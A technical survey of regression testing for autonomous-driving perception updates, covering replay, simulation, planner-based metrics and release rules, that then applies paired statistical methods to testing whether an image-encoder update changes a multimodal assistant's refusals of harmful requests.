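For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. The practitioners choose tests to suit the function and the evidence they need, rather than following a fixed order. For example, software simulation may be enough to check how a function behaves, but it cannot expose hardware failures or delays. Teams also return to earlier kinds of test as the software changes. Practice varies among these companies, but nine interviews are too few to show how common each approach is.

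Component tests are easy to run but predict danger poorly, because many perception errors don't affect how the car drives. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulator with Pylot, an open-source driving system. About 3% of perception errors led to a system failure such as a collision when small errors were included, compared with 19% of large errors. A component test can also favour the wrong version, as in the disparity experiment, where the depth model with the better score made car detection worse.

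### Replaying recorded drives

*Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) explains how replay works in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Each part of Apollo publishes its output as messages in a channel, and other parts subscribe to the channels they need. A recording stores the sensor data and all these messages. Engineers who replace the traffic-light detector can therefore run the new one on the recorded images and compare its output with the stored output.

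Suppose one recorded frame shows a junction where the old detector reported a red light.

1. The test program sends the recorded image to the new detector.
2. The new detector reports a green light.
3. The program finds the disagreement and flags the frame.
4. An engineer looks at the image to find out which detector is right.

If the light was red, the update has caused a negative flip, and the car might drive into crossing traffic. If the light was green, the update has corrected an old mistake. The program flags nothing when both detectors make the same mistake, so developers also need labelled recordings. They can find out whether a disagreement matters by passing both answers to the planner and comparing the routes it produces.

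Replaying full recordings wastes time, because a car may spend ten minutes in the same lane with nothing happening. Deng and colleagues' program, STRAP, converts each frame into a list of codes for the objects that the driving system detected, then shortens long stretches with identical codes and removes repeats. This cut the recordings by more than 34%, and they still exposed 99% of the artificial faults that the full ones did.

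STRAP could discard the recordings that would best show whether a new detector catches what the old one missed. If the old system missed a pedestrian, the codes for that frame are the same as for an empty road, and STRAP may discard it as a repeat. The artificial faults may also be easier to find than the subtle changes that come from retraining a network.

Replay has a more basic limit: the recording doesn't change in response to what the new software does. Suppose the old software kept driving at 15 metres per second, while the new software would have braked at 3 metres per second squared. After two seconds, the car would be 6 metres behind its recorded position, but the images would still show the view from the recorded position. The driver behind might also have braked, changed lanes or hit the car, and the recording would show none of this.

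An experiment in *iPad* (2025) suggests that collision scores from replayed traffic can be misleading. It compares scores for a driving model, also called iPad, in recorded traffic with results from a simulator in which other road users react. Versions of the model that did better on collision measures in the recorded traffic tended to drive worse in the simulator. A likely reason is that the recorded road users followed their old paths whatever the car did. The model's overall score and its progress along the route did predict better driving, so replay can still be informative if developers do not treat its collision counts as reliable predictions of real collisions.

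### Simulation and road tests

Closed-loop simulation removes this limit, because the car's actions change what its sensors receive next. It also lets developers search for dangerous situations. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) repeatedly altered the vehicles and pedestrians in simulated scenes to find scenes that Apollo's perception handled badly. They then had the whole system drive through those scenes and found serious failures, including collisions.

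A simulated collision does not show which part of the system caused it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues ran two existing search methods on Pylot, and 47 of the 98 failures from one method and 190 of the 265 from the other could not be traced to a single part of the system. A team that tests an update this way should run the old perception system through the same scenes to separate new failures from old ones.

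The test equipment can cause errors too. Pham and colleagues slowed their simulator to a fifth of normal speed while they took extra measurements inside Apollo's networks, because at full speed the measurements would have made Apollo drop frames and miss objects. Simulated sensor data also differ from real data. According to Hoss and colleagues, sensors interact with the real environment in ways that are hard to simulate, so real-world tests remain essential for perception.

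Waymo (2020), Alphabet's robotaxi company, described introducing its cars to a new area in stages. People first drive the cars. The software then drives with a trained operator on board, and the company removes the operator only after a separate safety review. If an operator takes over during a test, Waymo simulates what the car would have done otherwise. This gives the company evidence about whether the car would have crashed, but the result depends on how well the simulation predicts other people's behaviour.

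### Metrics that follow the planned path

Simulation takes much longer than a component test. In one study described below, a component test took about four minutes per detector, while a full set of simulated drives took three days. Researchers have therefore looked for component scores that give more weight to errors likely to change the driving. Ordinary average precision gives the same weight to missing a distant parked car as to missing a car braking just ahead.

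Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score called planning KL-divergence, or PKL. They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car would go, given the map and the objects around it. To test a detector, they run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, then measure how much the prediction changes:

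PKL = Σ D(p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | A(s)))

Here o* is the true list of objects, A(s) is the list that detector A produces from sensor data s, and p(x | …) is the probability the planner gives to each future position x. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The sum covers roughly the next four seconds in quarter-second steps.

Suppose there are only two possible positions, before a pedestrian crossing and past it. With the true objects, which include a pedestrian, the planner gives a 90% probability to stopping before the crossing. With a detector that misses the pedestrian, it gives only 10%. For that moment,

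D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76.

If the detector misses a parked car behind the vehicle instead, the prediction stays the same and D is 0. When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes where PKL and standard metrics ranked the severity of mistakes differently, people agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time.

PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. If the crossing is empty and a detector falsely detects a pedestrian, the probability of stopping might rise from 10% to 90%. D is again 1.76, although a needless stop is usually less dangerous than hitting somebody. The calculation also assumes that other road users do not react during those few seconds.

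Another difficulty is that the score depends on the planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) warns that results may change drastically with a different planner, and that the size of a PKL score is hard to interpret. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues applied PKL to every entry in a public detection contest and found that the scores were somewhat correlated with average precision. However, PKL responded differently to heavy traffic, speed, bends and junctions. This shows that PKL measures something different from average precision, but not that it predicts driving better.

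### Which scores predict good driving

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They put 16 detectors into the same driving system and ran each one over 36 simulated routes of about 1.5 kilometres. The table shows how strongly each component score correlated with the driving results, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

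| Component score | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Precision weighted by object orientation | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in the path's final point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed, was the best predictor of driving. Both planner-based scores predicted collisions less well than ordinary average precision. A version of average precision that gave more weight to nearby objects reached 0.955 for collisions.

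These results are evidence against relying on planner-based scores alone, but they do not refute PKL, because the study measured the distance between planned paths and did not test PKL. All the drives also used one planner, and half of the detectors were trained for only half as long as the rest, which probably widened the differences in quality. Successive versions of a commercial detector would be more alike, so a high correlation across these 16 detectors gives little assurance that a small gain in precision will make a car safer.

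No single metric has replaced PKL, but several newer ones use simple rules about distance, time and braking, which engineers can interpret without training a planner. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) propose a planning-aware precision metric that rejects a detection if it places an object's nearest surface more than half a metre too far away. To test it, they gave a planner the true positions of objects but shifted some by 0.6 metres. In the table, "nearby" means within 20 metres.

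| Error | Average precision | Planning-aware precision | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| Nearby objects too close | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Nearby objects too far away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Distant objects too close | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Distant objects too far away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

Average precision was almost the same whether nearby objects appeared too close or too far away, but the car drove much worse when they appeared too far away. Planning-aware precision was lower for that more dangerous error, but it fell just as sharply when distant objects appeared too far away, which barely affected the driving.

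Tanaka and colleagues also account for delay. A car keeps moving while its detector works, so a more accurate update can perform worse in traffic if it is slower. The detector BEVFusion had a higher average precision than TransFusion-L, 68.4 compared with 64.3, but took 119 milliseconds instead of 80. When the researchers compared each detector's results with where objects were by the time those results arrived, BEVFusion scored 49.2 and TransFusion-L scored 53.6.

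Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors as the braking or steering they would require. For an object moving at constant speed, the necessary braking is

a = v² / (2(R − vt))

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R is the distance between them and t is the reaction time. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If it detects the vehicle 40 metres away, it needs to brake at 3.2 metres per second squared. If an update delays detection until 20 metres, it needs 7.3, which is close to emergency braking. At 15 metres it needs 10.7, above the limit of 10 that Kaul and colleagues assume for a car.

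They score a missed object by the hardest braking needed at any moment, and a false detection by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. In one recording, a detector reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Braking for it would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour. Across two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error.

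This helps a team decide which of thousands of errors to examine first. Kaul and colleagues caution that their metrics cannot replace closed-loop tests. The calculation also ignores lanes and road boundaries, so it can flag a vehicle that is safely separated from the car. *EPSM* partly addresses this by scoring lane detection together with object detection.

*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) identifies the objects that could matter to any planner, so testers don't have to choose a specific one. An object is relevant if, in the worst case, it could limit the car's safe actions. The result is a cautious list of objects that perception must not miss, but so far the method covers only collisions on motorways.

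### The false-braking recall of 2021

A Tesla recall, described in the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, shows how a software update can disrupt perception without any new network. According to the report, Tesla released version 2021.36.5.2 late on 23 October 2021 to cars in the limited early-access programme for its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software.

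The update introduced a communication fault between two computer chips that occurred when the car woke from a mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip could then run less consistently. When other vehicles were present, the networks sometimes produced negative speeds, which could set off false collision warnings or automatic emergency braking.

A wrong speed estimate can make a car brake unnecessarily. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, one 40 metres behind the other. The gap stays constant, so the rear car has no need to brake. If its perception system reports that the car ahead is moving towards it at 5 metres per second, the apparent closing speed is 20 metres per second, and the braking formula gives a demand of 5.9 metres per second squared. This example is only an illustration, because the report does not describe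 Tesla's braking software.

Customers began to report false braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the warnings and emergency braking, restored an older version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault and found its cause by the evening. Tesla tested a corrected version overnight, began sending it out on Monday and decided on a recall on Tuesday. It received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

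The first filing with NHTSA listed 11,704 cars, and an amended filing in December listed 11,728. By 12 November, all the cars had the corrected version or a later one.

The limited release kept the fault from reaching Tesla's other customers, and being able to restore older software shortened the exposure. But disabling emergency braking removed a protection that drivers might have needed. A safe rollback plan has to account for what the system will do without the withdrawn feature.

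Ordinary replay could easily miss this fault because it depended on how the car had woken up. A test that fed good recordings to software already running normally would not have reproduced it. The report does not describe Tesla's tests before the release, so it is unclear which step failed. Not every regression would be found this quickly. A driver notices when the car brakes for no reason, but may never learn that emergency braking would have failed to react to a pedestrian.

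### Rules for changed software

Several standards and one regulation bear on such updates. They differ in the kind of failure they address and in their legal force.

| Document | Main subject | What it means for a perception update |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, current edition from 2018 | Danger from faults in electronic systems | Developers analyse the effects of a change on safety before they make it |
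| ISO 21448, full standard from 2022 | Danger from systems that work as designed but are inadequate | Developers look for conditions, such as low sun, in which perception could cause harm |
| ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | Developers give evidence about the AI component and its data throughout its life |
| UL 4600 | Products that operate without human supervision | The manufacturer keeps its safety case up to date as the product changes |
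| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle software updates | The manufacturer runs an approved update process and checks whether an update affects the vehicle's approval |

The Tesla fault is the first kind of danger, because the chips did not communicate as intended. ISO 21448 covers cases such as a detector that runs without a fault but fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. An update can cause both kinds of problem, so teams need to check for each.

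ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis, in which developers identify which parts of the system and which earlier safety work a change affects. This is hard for learned perception. Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, point out that a small change can spread through perception, planning and control, whereas traditional regression testing assumes that its effects stay local. Developers who retest only the parts they expect to change may miss harmful effects elsewhere. Hoss and colleagues note that ISO 26262 also implicitly assumes a complete specification, but nobody can write one for everything a perception system should recognise.

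A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600 lists claims the manufacturer must support but leaves the choice of tests largely open. In the early version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, the manufacturer needed at least the rates of missed objects and false detections to support a claim that perception performs acceptably. Those rates alone would not distinguish a missed parked car from a missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path, so the quality of the safety case depends on what else the manufacturer measures.

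UN Regulation 156 is binding in countries that apply it, including European Union members and Japan. The manufacturer must be able to identify the software on each vehicle and the vehicles each update is for. If an update affects functions that an authority has approved, the manufacturer must go back to that authority. The regulation governs this process but sets no minimum accuracy for a new detector. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that under type approval, the manufacturer first decides whether its safety case is ready, and the authority then decides whether the system may go on the road.

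The United States relies more on action after deployment. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes how federal regulators use defect investigations, mandatory crash reports and recalls, while permit rules vary by state. Ideas under discussion include national scenario tests and a requirement to submit safety cases.

### How Waymo approves a release

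In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo lists the twelve criteria it uses to review new releases. Each review covers a specific combination of hardware and software on a specific vehicle for a specific use, and considers where and at what scale the company wants to operate. Approval in one city therefore does not show that the same software is ready for another.

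Several criteria would catch different effects of a perception update.

- Collision avoidance. Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so better results with cars cannot compensate for failing a group with pedestrians.
- Predicted collisions. The company estimates collisions per million miles at different levels of severity. It compares the estimates with human driving and also checks whether the new release has become worse than earlier ones.
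- Severe risks. Reviewers examine situations with a high potential for injury, and whether the company is still discovering new kinds.
- Impeded progress. Waymo measures improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles, including the delays they cause to others.

The last criterion matters because a car that never moves would score well if harm were the only measure, as would an assistant that refuses every request. Waymo also counts excessive caution as a failure in its rules, especially near fast roads, where a stopped car can be dangerous.

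Reviewers then judge the results as a whole. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one reliable number. They also separate predictions made before a release from crash data gathered afterwards, which can confirm or contradict those predictions.

The paper does not publish the minimum scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much deterioration Waymo would accept. It is also a company's account of its own method, not independent evidence that the method works. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to decide when a system is ready. Practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues still found it difficult to judge whether their evidence was comprehensive enough.

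### What transfers to language models

Replay also works well for testing multimodal assistants. A laboratory can run a stored photograph and request through the old and new versions of an assistant and compare the complete replies. For a single answer, this is more informative than replay in driving, because the assistant's reply doesn't affect the photograph, whereas a car's actions affect what its sensors would record next.

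Recorded inputs are also less reliable for testing longer conversations, because the new version may respond differently from the old one. If the old version answered the first request and the new one refuses, the user's recorded second message may no longer make sense. Similarly, an agent that operates a computer changes the next screenshot with every click. Testing these systems requires a simulated user or a copy of the software that responds to the agent's actions, much like closed-loop simulation for cars. Simulated users can be unrealistic too, so a small, reversible release is still useful, as it is for cars.

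Separate minimum scores would also suit multimodal assistants. An encoder that reads receipts better should not pass if it has started to miss warning labels. A laboratory could weight perception errors by their consequences, so that confusing "0.5 mg" with "5 mg" counts more than misreading a brand name. But it would have to choose many of those weights by judgement, because there is no equivalent of the braking formula for calculating the harm from a wrong answer about medicine.

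Driving is a much narrower task than a multimodal assistant's. A robotaxi company can limit its cars to certain roads, weather and speeds, and the cars' possible actions are mostly steering, accelerating and braking. Users can send an assistant almost any picture and ask almost anything about it. Some deliberately look for requests that get round its refusals, so a test set that represents ordinary use will miss these attacks. Waymo handles attackers mainly under a separate cybersecurity criterion, but a language model's refusals are meant to handle attackers as well as ordinary users.

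The planner's interface also limits the comparison between driving systems and AI assistants. A planner that reads an object list receives the same kind of list after a perception update, with better or worse contents, so the update hardly changes the form of its input. Driving metrics that compare detected objects with real ones would not reveal a change in an assistant's refusals caused by the form of its input, so a laboratory has to measure the assistant's behaviour directly.

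The largest difference is in measuring harm. A company can count crashes and compare its rate with that of human drivers, but people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. An explanation of which cleaning products produce toxic gas could protect one reader and help another hurt somebody. Any harm may occur weeks later without the developer ever finding out. Test results can also depend on the judge, as they did when Llama Guard and human raters assessed LLaVA's encoder layers.

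Hazard recognition is the safety behaviour most similar to driving. Whether a railway track runs behind the man in a photograph has a definite answer, and the possible injury is physical. A laboratory could therefore adapt the driving industry's tests to hazard recognition with few changes. To test refusals, it first has to decide which requests the system should refuse, because the same change could be an improvement under one policy and a regression under another.

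## Measuring whether an update changed safety behaviour

Suppose a laboratory has replaced the image encoder in its assistant and wants to know whether the assistant still refuses harmful requests. The laboratory replays 2,000 stored harmful requests, each with an image, through the old and new versions. An automatic judge labels every reply as a refusal or an answer. The old version refuses 1,900 requests and the new one refuses 1,890, so the refusal rate falls from 95.0% to 94.5%. Because both versions received the same requests, the laboratory can also compare their replies to each request.

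| | New version refuses | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 1,840 | 60 |
| Old version answers | 50 | 50 |

### Negative flips

The 60 newly answered requests in the top right cell are negative flips, and the 50 newly refused ones are positive flips. For harmless requests, a negative flip is a new refusal, and for hazards it is a warning that the updated model no longer gives.

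An average hides individual flips because it shows only the net change, here 10 requests. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong. In the example, this rate is 60/1,900, or 3.2%, about six times the drop in the refusal rate.

Flips are common even when an update is a clear improvement. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) tested a replacement for the search component that finds passages for a language model to read. On one set of 3,452 questions, the old component found a relevant passage for 1,600 and the new one for 2,959. The new component still failed on 63 questions where the old one had succeeded. Even adjusting a setting of the old component caused 20 to 23 such failures, so almost any change causes some flips.

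*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of the Llama language model on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. The newer version's accuracy was 1.6 points higher overall, but it did better on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3% by more than run-to-run variation could explain. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics.

A laboratory still needs full testing because it cannot yet reliably predict which cases an update will flip. Sheng and Lu tried signals such as the model's confidence and the distance between the two versions' outputs, but none worked best across tasks and updates. These studies all measured correct answers, not refusals.

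### McNemar's test

Could the 60 and the 50 differ by chance? McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 1,890 requests on which the versions agree, because they carry no information about which version refuses more. If the update had no overall effect, each of the other 110 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With b negative and c positive flips, the statistic is

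(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 50)² / 110 = 0.91

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.34, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not detect a significant difference. Software can give slightly different values. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, computes the exact coin-toss probability when there are fewer than 25 flips and applies a small correction when there are 25 or more. With that correction, the p-value here would be 0.39.

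Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the difference, which measures its uncertainty, is 0.52 percentage points. It would have been 0.71 points if the laboratory had tested each version on a different set of 2,000 requests.

### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that a non-significant result can occur because there is no difference or because the test is too small to detect one. Suppose the laboratory had used only 200 requests and found 6 negative and 5 positive flips. The p-value would be even higher, about 0.76, although the laboratory would know far less about the update's effect. If a rule approves any update without a statistically significant loss, an update that reduces safety is therefore more likely to pass when the test is small.

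A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the update. Before the test, the laboratory fixes a margin, the largest worsening it would accept. It then calculates how large the loss could plausibly be and approves the update only if that figure is below the margin. For n requests, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The first term is the observed loss of 0.5 points, and the second adds 0.86 points for uncertainty. The true loss could therefore be as high as about 1.4 points, so the update fails if the margin is 1 point. In the test with 200 requests, the upper bound on the loss would be 3.2 points.

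Failing means that the laboratory has not shown the update to be safe enough, not that the update is harmful. With 2,000 requests and 110 flips, the update would pass only with a split of 56 to 54 or better. For an 80% chance of passing, the laboratory would need about 3,400 requests if the true loss were zero, and about 13,600 if it were half a point.

The choice of release rule can greatly affect whether a harmful update is released. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an update that lowers a score by 0.20 when the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks updates only when the harm is statistically significant would release this one 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority rule.

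Ten updates in a row could each pass while losing slightly less than a point, and together lose nearly ten. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from earlier work on approving changes to deployed systems. Comparing each update with a fixed older version, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal the decline.

### The noise floor

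The same system can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely word, but small differences in how the hardware adds numbers can still change the reply.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful text requests to four models, five times each at temperature 0. The judge's label changed at least once for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model, and for 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

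A laboratory can measure this noise floor by running the old version twice with the product's settings and comparing the results. If the second run of the old encoder produces 49 apparent negative flips and 51 positive ones, most of the 110 flips between the old and new versions are probably noise. A team that treated all 60 negative flips as damage from the update would waste much of its time.

It would also be wrong to conclude that the update had no effect because 110 is close to 100. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why in a study of medical AI agents. Let p be the old version's chance of refusing a request and q the new version's. The chance that the two replies differ is

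½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The first term is the average of the two versions' noise floors, and only the squared term comes from the difference between them. If the chance of refusing falls from 90% to 80%, the chance of an answer doubles. The replies then differ 26% of the time, but 25 of those 26 percentage points are noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a test that accounts for the direction of change, such as McNemar's.

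Repeated runs reduce the noise. Suppose the new version is as noisy as the old one, so that noise accounts for 100 of the 110 flips. If the laboratory ran each version five times, averaged the results for each request and still found a loss of 0.5 points, the upper bound would fall from 1.4 to about 0.95 points, and the update would narrowly pass. More runs cannot remove the uncertainty due to the choice of test requests, so the laboratory may also need more requests.

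Single runs can miss real changes and show false ones. In Cacioli's comparison, single runs at temperature 0 missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes they showed were noise. A majority vote over several replies would make the results look steadier but would hide failures that users experience. If the system refuses a request four times out of five, the majority result is a refusal, although one user in five gets an answer.

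Noise also makes it risky to build a test only from cases that the old version passed. If the laboratory kept only the 1,900 requests that the old version refused in its first run and ran the same version on them again, it would find 49 negative flips and no positive ones, so an unchanged system would appear to have become significantly worse.

When an update includes a newly trained projector, training it again from another random starting point could give a system that refuses more or less often. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) separates this variation between training runs, which only more runs can reduce, from the noise that a larger test set reduces. Testing one trained projector is enough to approve that projector, but not to show that the training method is safe.

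### Errors by the automatic judge

A judge that mislabels 2% of replies at random will create about 78 apparent flips among 2,000 pairs even when nothing has changed. Real error rates may well be higher. Larsen had two language models label the same replies, and they agreed on 89.1%. A judge's verdict can also change on repeated trials. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that this happened at rates of 13.3% and 13.9% for two models at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the rates to 2.8% and 7.9%.

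Random errors by the judge add noise and make a real difference look slightly smaller, but errors that favour one version are worse. A new encoder might lead the assistant to decline more gently, for example by offering safer advice, and a judge that looks for blunt refusals would then wrongly record a loss of safety. The laboratory should use the same version of the judge for both sets of replies, and relabel the old ones if the judge has changed since the last release.

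Balachandran shows that human labels are informative only where two versions disagree, so human reviewers can concentrate on 110 pairs in this example instead of 2,000. They should see both kinds of flip without knowing which version wrote which reply. If they checked only the 60 negative flips, their corrections could only make the update look better. They also need to check a sample of the pairs with matching verdicts, because the judge may have hidden a flip by mislabelling one reply. Balachandran's mathematical guarantees do not cover open-ended answers scored by a judge, so here the approach saves work but does not guarantee the result.

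### Many categories

Suppose the 2,000 requests cover 20 categories of 100 each, and 20 of the 60 negative flips concern self-harm, with no positive flips there. The overall p-value is still 0.34, but the system's score on self-harm has fallen by 20 percentage points, far more than chance would explain.

Testing every category separately makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if nothing has changed. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each category would need a p-value below 0.0025. The self-harm result would be well below that threshold. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues applied this correction in the blank-image study, 16 of the 17 clear shifts remained.

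This correction is unsuitable as a rule for approving releases because it makes harm harder to detect. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated an update that lowered one category's score by slightly more than the tolerance. A rule that released any update without significant harm approved this one 92.7% of the time when that was the only category and 99.7% when there were 32. The violation was deliberately tiny, and the rule would catch a large one more often.

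A non-inferiority rule that requires every category to pass needs no correction for multiple testing. A harmful update can pass only if the damaged category passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the number of other categories. In the simulation with 32 categories, the harmful update passed 2.6% of the time.

The drawback is that good updates often fail. If each of 32 categories had an independent 95% chance of passing, all 32 would pass only 19% of the time. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Zhang, Wu and Qian's procedure kept the old model in every run, even when average accuracy had improved, because the tests were too small to prove safety.

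Trying more candidates on the same test also raises the chance that a harmful one passes by luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed. Without a correction for multiple tests, they released at least one 97.5% of the time. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Alternatively, a laboratory can choose one encoder using separate development data and test only that one.

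### Rare failures

If a system gives no dangerous answer in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 requests, a laboratory would need about 30,000 trials without one.

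The same arithmetic limits tests of individual categories. With 100 requests and no negative flips, the loss could still be as high as 3 points, so the test cannot meet a 1-point margin unless positive flips offset the uncertainty. The laboratory has to collect more requests for the categories that matter most or accept wider margins for the rest.

When failures are few but not zero, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which *evalci* also provides, is safer than the bell-curve approximation. One failure in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. Sending 30 requests ten times each does not count as 300 independent trials, because a system that handles a request well once will probably do so again. The bounds apply only to requests like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

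### What the test set needs

The test must include both harmful and harmless requests, with some harmless ones that sound risky, so that the laboratory can distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in the refusal threshold. The old version should refuse some of the harmless requests and answer others, because if it answered them all, the test could not show whether the update made the system less strict.

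The laboratory should send both kinds of request in several forms, or arms.

| Arm | What a difference between versions suggests |
|---|---|
| No image | Something besides perception has changed, if the language component was meant to stay the same |
| Blank image | The form of the visual tokens has changed, because there is no content to gain or lose |
| Unrelated photographs | Ordinary images affect refusals even when the request does not depend on them |
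| Images that the request depends on | The new version perceives something different, or responds differently to the form |

A blank image cannot replace photographs in these tests. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' tests, a blank image had no clear effect on GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off, while twenty everyday photographs used in rotation made the model considerably less strict. If an update changes the number of visual tokens, the test also needs a condition with filler text of matching length.

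*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tests models on images and on altered versions that should keep the same meaning. It contains 1,200 harmful instructions written out as images, such as a request for a napalm recipe, and a harmless version of each, such as a request for a lasagne recipe. Each image also comes in five variations: rotated, in smaller type, over a photograph, over random noise, and translated into Chinese. The user only asks the model to describe the image, so the researchers count a plain refusal as excessive caution. The ideal reply describes the image and warns about its content without repeating harmful details.

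Such variations can change refusal rates considerably. With a noisy background, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the harmful images rose from 70% to 82%. The Gemini and GPT-5 models were more stable, with average changes below 5 percentage points. A laboratory can test both versions of its own system on these variations to check whether the update has made refusals more sensitive to them.

A change that preserves an image's meaning for people may still make it harder for a model to read. In a preliminary test, smaller type lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.92 to 0.72 on harmless images and from 0.70 to 0.34 on their harmful counterparts. Because the score also fell on the harmless images, part of the drop on the harmful ones may reflect difficulty reading the text rather than a change in caution. Smaller type is also a useful check on an update that lowers resolution, because both leave fewer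 pixels per letter.

*DUAL-Bench* consists of images of text, so laboratories need to supplement it with photographs of real hazards. Six versions of one instruction are not independent cases, so a laboratory should group them together when it calculates uncertainty. Otherwise, it will overstate how much evidence it has.

### Which component caused the change

If an update replaces the encoder and also trains the language model further, a laboratory can separate the effects of the two changes by testing all four combinations of old and new components on the same requests. Suppose the four combinations have these refusal rates on the 2,000 harmful requests.

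| | Old language component | New language component |
|---|---|---|
| Old perception component | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| New perception component | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The released system loses only 0.5 points overall, from 95.0% to 94.5%. But the new perception component costs 3.0 points with the old language component and 1.5 with the new one. The extra training of the language component has hidden most of the damage. The interaction, which measures how far the effect of one component depends on the other, is

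94.5 − 92.0 − 96.0 + 95.0 = 1.5 points

The new perception component has an average effect of −2.25 points across the two language components, and the new language component has an average effect of +1.75 points across the two perception components. These effects add up to the loss of 0.5 points. The laboratory can apply the paired tests to any two cells, but it needs more data to measure the interaction precisely, because the interaction estimate combines the noise of all four cells.

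If the language component has not changed, the left-hand column is enough. Irankhah and Arif made this kind of comparison by giving passages from the old and new search components to the same language model. When the new component no longer found the relevant passage for a question, the model sometimes no longer answered it correctly, which linked the component's flips to the behaviour of the whole system.

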